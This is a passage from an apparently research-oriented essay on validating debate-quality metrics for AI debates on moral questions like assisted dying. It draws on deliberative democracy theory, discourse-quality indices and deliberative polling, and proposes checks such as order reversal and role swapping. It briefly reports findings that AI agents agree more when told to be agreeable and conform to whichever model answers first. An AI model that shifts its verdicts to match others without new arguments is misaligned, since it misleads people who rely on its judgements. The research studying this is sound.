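Philosophers disagree about whether a ratio like 19 or 199 can be correct. Estlund assumes in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* that some political choices are better than others by standards that are in some way objective. If so, there may be a right answer about the bill, and good reasoning may help people find it. A debater who has to answer the best objection is more likely to notice a mistake, whether the argument is about an election or autonomy.

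Nobody can confirm this by looking up the answer, but researchers can look for evidence against it. If debates with more crux engagement are right more often, they should also agree with one another more often. Two independent debates that each have a 60% chance of reaching the right verdict on a yes-or-no question will agree 52% of the time, and at 80% they will agree 68% of the time. So if high-scoring debates on the same moral questions contradict each other as often as low-scoring ones do, the metric probably isn't a good guide to which debates reach the right moral verdict. More agreement would be only weak evidence in its favour, since AI systems with similar training may make the same moral error.

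Other philosophers, such as J. L. Mackie in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), argue that there are no objective values. On this view, neither ratio can be accurate, so a metric's success at predicting accuracy is irrelevant to the choice between them. The metric could still help expose other mistakes. David Hume, who denied that reason alone could tell people what to want, accepted in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that a desire can be unreasonable in a loose sense if it rests on a false belief, or if someone chooses means that won't achieve their end. B's opposition might rest on a false belief about which patients apply, for instance. The metric's record on forecasts is a reason to think high-scoring debates would correct this kind of mistake.

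A third possibility is that a good process is part of what makes the outcome right. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls contrasted criminal trials with gambling. A trial can reach the wrong verdict, because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't. But if people gamble freely and nobody cheats, the result is fair because the bets were fair, and there is no separate standard for who should end up with the money. If decisions about assisted dying are like gambling in this respect, a measure of the process is valuable even if it doesn't predict anything.

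Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics gives discussion a similar importance. As Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) summarise it in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect comes to accept its consequences through argument, without coercion. Crux engagement captures some of this exchange of reasons. But when two AI systems debate assisted dying, no patient or relative has agreed to anything. On this view, a high score for their debate has little value in itself, although the debate might help the people affected have a better discussion of their own.

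Estlund argues that a fair process isn't enough. A legislature could hold a full debate on a bill and then decide by coin toss, and no process is fairer between two options. If that seems a terrible way to decide, we must think that listening to the arguments makes a good decision more likely. Even if we say the process matters because it gives more weight to better reasons, we need a standard, separate from the process, for which reasons are better. Crux engagement needs such a standard too, because a debate full of bad reasons can get a perfect score unless someone decides which reasons are good.

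Estlund and Habermas don't necessarily disagree here. Trejo Mathys describes both as offering epistemic accounts of democracy, in which it matters how a decision relates to some standard of correctness. That standard can be what people would accept in an ideal discussion, because they may accept something else in a real one. A process metric could then measure how close a debate comes to the ideal, but a debate that comes close can still reach a different conclusion than the ideal discussion would.

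In Estlund's theory, a law can be legitimate even if it is mistaken, but it must come from a fair procedure that, on grounds all reasonable citizens can accept, is better than chance and better than the alternatives at finding right answers. To justify a debate procedure this way, researchers would need evidence that it beats chance on moral questions, which they can't get from outcomes. Estlund also argues that citizens may refuse to hand over their moral judgement to an expert, however reliable. B could therefore accept that crux engagement is an excellent guide to good reasoning and still have no duty to adopt the conclusion of the highest-scoring debate.

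### Why convergence means something different

Forecasters who start from the same assumptions should agree once they have shared their evidence, but A and B have no such reason to end up with the same ratio, because a ratio of 19 isn't a forecast. Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about such matters even after free discussion.

Researchers should therefore measure convergence separately for facts and values. The gap between A's and B's estimates of pressured requests fell from 95 to zero, which is a good sign if they got there by sharing evidence. The gap between their ratios stayed at 180, which doesn't mean the debate failed. It would be more worrying if B had suddenly adopted A's ratio without hearing a new argument, especially since simple instructions to be agreeable can make AI agents agree more on opinion questions. The Martingale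 Scores for r/ChangeMyView are hard to interpret because the rule that updates should average zero applies to the probability that something is true.

Agreement can also come from vague wording. A and B would both endorse a statement that the law should respect dying people's wishes and protect the vulnerable, but it wouldn't help anyone decide how to vote on the bill. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) raises a similar concern about the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, but Flechtner argues this can't show whether they reasoned their way to common ground or the system just found wording everyone could accept.

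Flechtner's alternative is meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how the relevant considerations bear on the options. People can share this understanding and still want different things. The Deliberative Reason Index measures it by asking participants to rate statements about an issue and rank policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between these two correlations.

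Suppose A's and B's ratings correlate at −0.5 and their rankings at −0.6. The gap is 0.1, so the index is 0.8, even though they disagree about nearly everything. If their ratings had correlated at 0.3 and their rankings at −0.5, the gap would be 0.8 and the index −0.6, because they would share many concerns but draw very different conclusions from them.

Flechtner reports on 1,980 runs in which groups of five AI agents answered these surveys on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. Two thirds of the runs included a discussion between surveys. The discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of respect, justification and similar qualities, about the same as the 2.98 for a human comparison group. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, discussion raised the index by only about 0.03 (95% interval −0.004 to 0.076), compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The largest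 gain was on a question about a bridge, and the index fell on more contested questions about health care and begging. So agents can score well on how they talk even when discussion does little to make their conclusions fit their reasons better.

One weakness of the index is that five agents with identical answers score a perfect 1, since every correlation is 1 and there are no gaps. The AI groups started out a third as diverse as the human ones, so they may have had less to gain. But when researchers gave agents personas based on real participants, the groups became more diverse than the human ones and the index still didn't rise. This was a pilot with only 60 discussions, so it doesn't rule out a modest improvement.

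### The Discourse Quality Index

The automated measure in Flechtner's comparison is a version of the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues built from Habermas's theory. Coders take each speech that makes a demand and score it in seven categories: whether the speaker could take part freely, how fully they justified the demand, whether they appealed to the common good, three kinds of respect, and whether they proposed a compromise. Habermas also requires sincerity, but the researchers left it out because nobody can observe it.

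The researchers tested the index on 56 speeches from a 1998 debate on women's issues in the House of Commons. Two of them coded the speeches independently and agreed on 91.5% of 504 judgements. A third of those judgements were on points where every speech got the same code. On the rest, they agreed 87% of the time. That is still good, but coders who hadn't designed the index might agree less.

This is evidence of reliability only. Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009), in *Conclusion and research outlook*, acknowledge that an index can pass reliability tests without being valid. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that research has not established what score separates good deliberation from bad. Other critics object that the underlying theory leaves out humour, which can make a debate more open, or that it gives too little attention to the substance of arguments.

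The category for counterarguments comes closest to measuring crux engagement, but it rewards different behaviour. A speaker gets 0 for ignoring a counterargument, 1 for mentioning it only to criticise it, 2 for acknowledging it neutrally and 3 for saying something positive about it. One member of parliament got a 2 for replying, "I hear what the hon. Lady says." If one speaker bluntly showed that another's main argument relied on a false statistic, the rebuttal would probably get a 1. A crux-engagement score would credit that rebuttal but not the polite reply.

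The index may also favour one side of the assisted-dying debate. Speakers get credit for appealing to the common good, either as the greatest good for the greatest number or, following Rawls, as help for the least advantaged. B's concern for vulnerable patients fits the second description. A's claim that each patient has a right to decide fits neither, so A would need another argument to get the same credit. Before using a measure based on a theory of good deliberation, researchers should check whether the theory favours one side.

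These details matter more now that AI judges apply the index at scale. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), a language model scores each relevant chat message on seven similar dimensions, and the total is the study's main outcome. If a change to the discussion made people more polite and less willing to challenge bad arguments, the total could go up.

### Deliberative polling

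A deliberative poll compares people's opinions before and after they discuss an issue in good conditions. One such poll, America in One Room, brought more than 500 randomly selected American voters together for a weekend in 2019 to discuss five major issues. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, reports that about a year later the participants' voting intentions and actual voting still differed significantly from a control group's.

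Their opinions may have been less durable. PolicyEd (2022), a teaching site, reports that participants moderated their political attitudes in the short run, and asks students why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". Their return fits two explanations. The weekend may have given people a chance to think carefully before ordinary political life pulled them back, or the friendly setting may have moved them more than the arguments did.

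The control group rules out the possibility that everyone's voting changed in the same way, but it doesn't separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of spending a weekend on politics. Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* says that the people most likely to vote a year later had come to follow politics more closely, which could happen after a good discussion or a mediocre one. It also describes a tradition that doubts whether collective decisions can express the will of the people at all, given manipulation, apathy and the effort of becoming informed.

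Organisers could repeat the earlier randomised experiment with people, requiring some groups to answer each other's cruxes, and use such polls to look for differences a year later.

### Checks that don't need a right answer

Researchers can have each side summarise the other's view, then ask the other side whether the summary is fair. If A writes that B thinks suicide is always wrong, B should reject this, because B's objection is about pressure. Much of A's case may have been aimed at a position B doesn't hold. Passing this check shows that the sides understand each other, but not that either is right. AI debaters might accept any polite summary, so researchers should include some summaries with deliberate errors and see whether the debaters reject them.

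Another check is to change the speaking order. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had AI models decide who was at fault in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their first answers independently, they agreed on 66% of the dilemmas. When Claude went first and GPT-4.1 could see its answer, first-round agreement rose to nearly 90%. In the reverse order, it fell to 40%. Sachdeva and van Nuenen note that newer models might behave differently.

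They also ran each experiment only once, so some verdicts on individual dilemmas could have changed by chance. To allow for this, researchers should repeat debates in both the same order and the reverse order. If 12% of verdicts change when the order stays the same and 30% change when it is reversed, reversing the order adds about 18 percentage points. They should also swap roles, so that the model that defended the bill now opposes it. If the stronger model wins whichever side it argues, the verdict reflects the debaters' skill more than the merits of assisted dying. However, a judge that always votes against the bill would pass both tests.

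Researchers can ask human judges a few months later whether they still endorse their verdict and their reasons for it. Judges who were swayed by a fluent speaker may have changed their minds by then. But people also stick to earlier answers out of habit, so continued endorsement is only modest evidence of good reasoning. This check doesn't work on an AI judge that has no memory of the debate, because its new answer would only show what it thinks without having heard the arguments.

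Finally, experts can rate the reasoning without seeing the metric's score. *DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) used people's preferences this way to validate a measure of how well an AI system's answer covers different perspectives. Three annotators ranked answers to 100 debatable questions, and their rankings correlated at 0.84 to 0.91. So people can agree closely about the quality of an answer even without a single correct answer to compare it with. But on assisted dying, experts who support the bill may simply prefer A's arguments. The researchers should recruit experts from both sides and check that the metric predicts each group's ratings.

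### Replacing one unvalidated metric with another

One objection is that nobody has validated these checks on moral questions either. Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, illustrate the difficulty. They had language models write and apply new scoring guides for discussions in the Israeli parliament, and measured how well different models agreed on the scores. Because agreement isn't validity, they also compared the scores with another language model's judgements of whether each run of three consecutive turns was good or bad deliberation. People checked some of those judgements. The correlations were all above 0.58, so the two ways of scoring a discussion give similar results, but both could reward the same superficial qualities.

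People can recognise some failures in a debate without knowing the right answer. In a debate about whether assisted dying should be legal, for example, they can see that something is wrong if the verdict depends on who speaks first, or if one debater has spent the debate attacking a view that the other doesn't hold. Checking for such failures can give people a reason to distrust a debate, although passing the checks doesn't show that its conclusion is right. Expert ratings don't have this advantage, because a low rating may itself be a mistake.

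Researchers can also try the checks on forecasting questions first. If verdicts that stay the same when the speaking order is reversed are more accurate there, that check has some validation. Researchers can then test whether crux engagement predicts stable verdicts on both kinds of question. Suppose reversing the order changes the verdict in 10% of high-engagement debates about forecasts and 25% of low-engagement ones. If the figures for value questions are 12% and 26%, the link between crux engagement and at least one sign of good reasoning has carried over. As before, researchers should compare debates on the same question with the same judge.

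This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a stable verdict may indicate accuracy on forecasts but only shared prejudice on moral questions. But the metric could still fail this test on value questions. If high-engagement debates about assisted dying and similar issues were just as sensitive to speaking order as the rest, researchers would have good reason not to use the metric there, even if it still predicted accurate forecasts.
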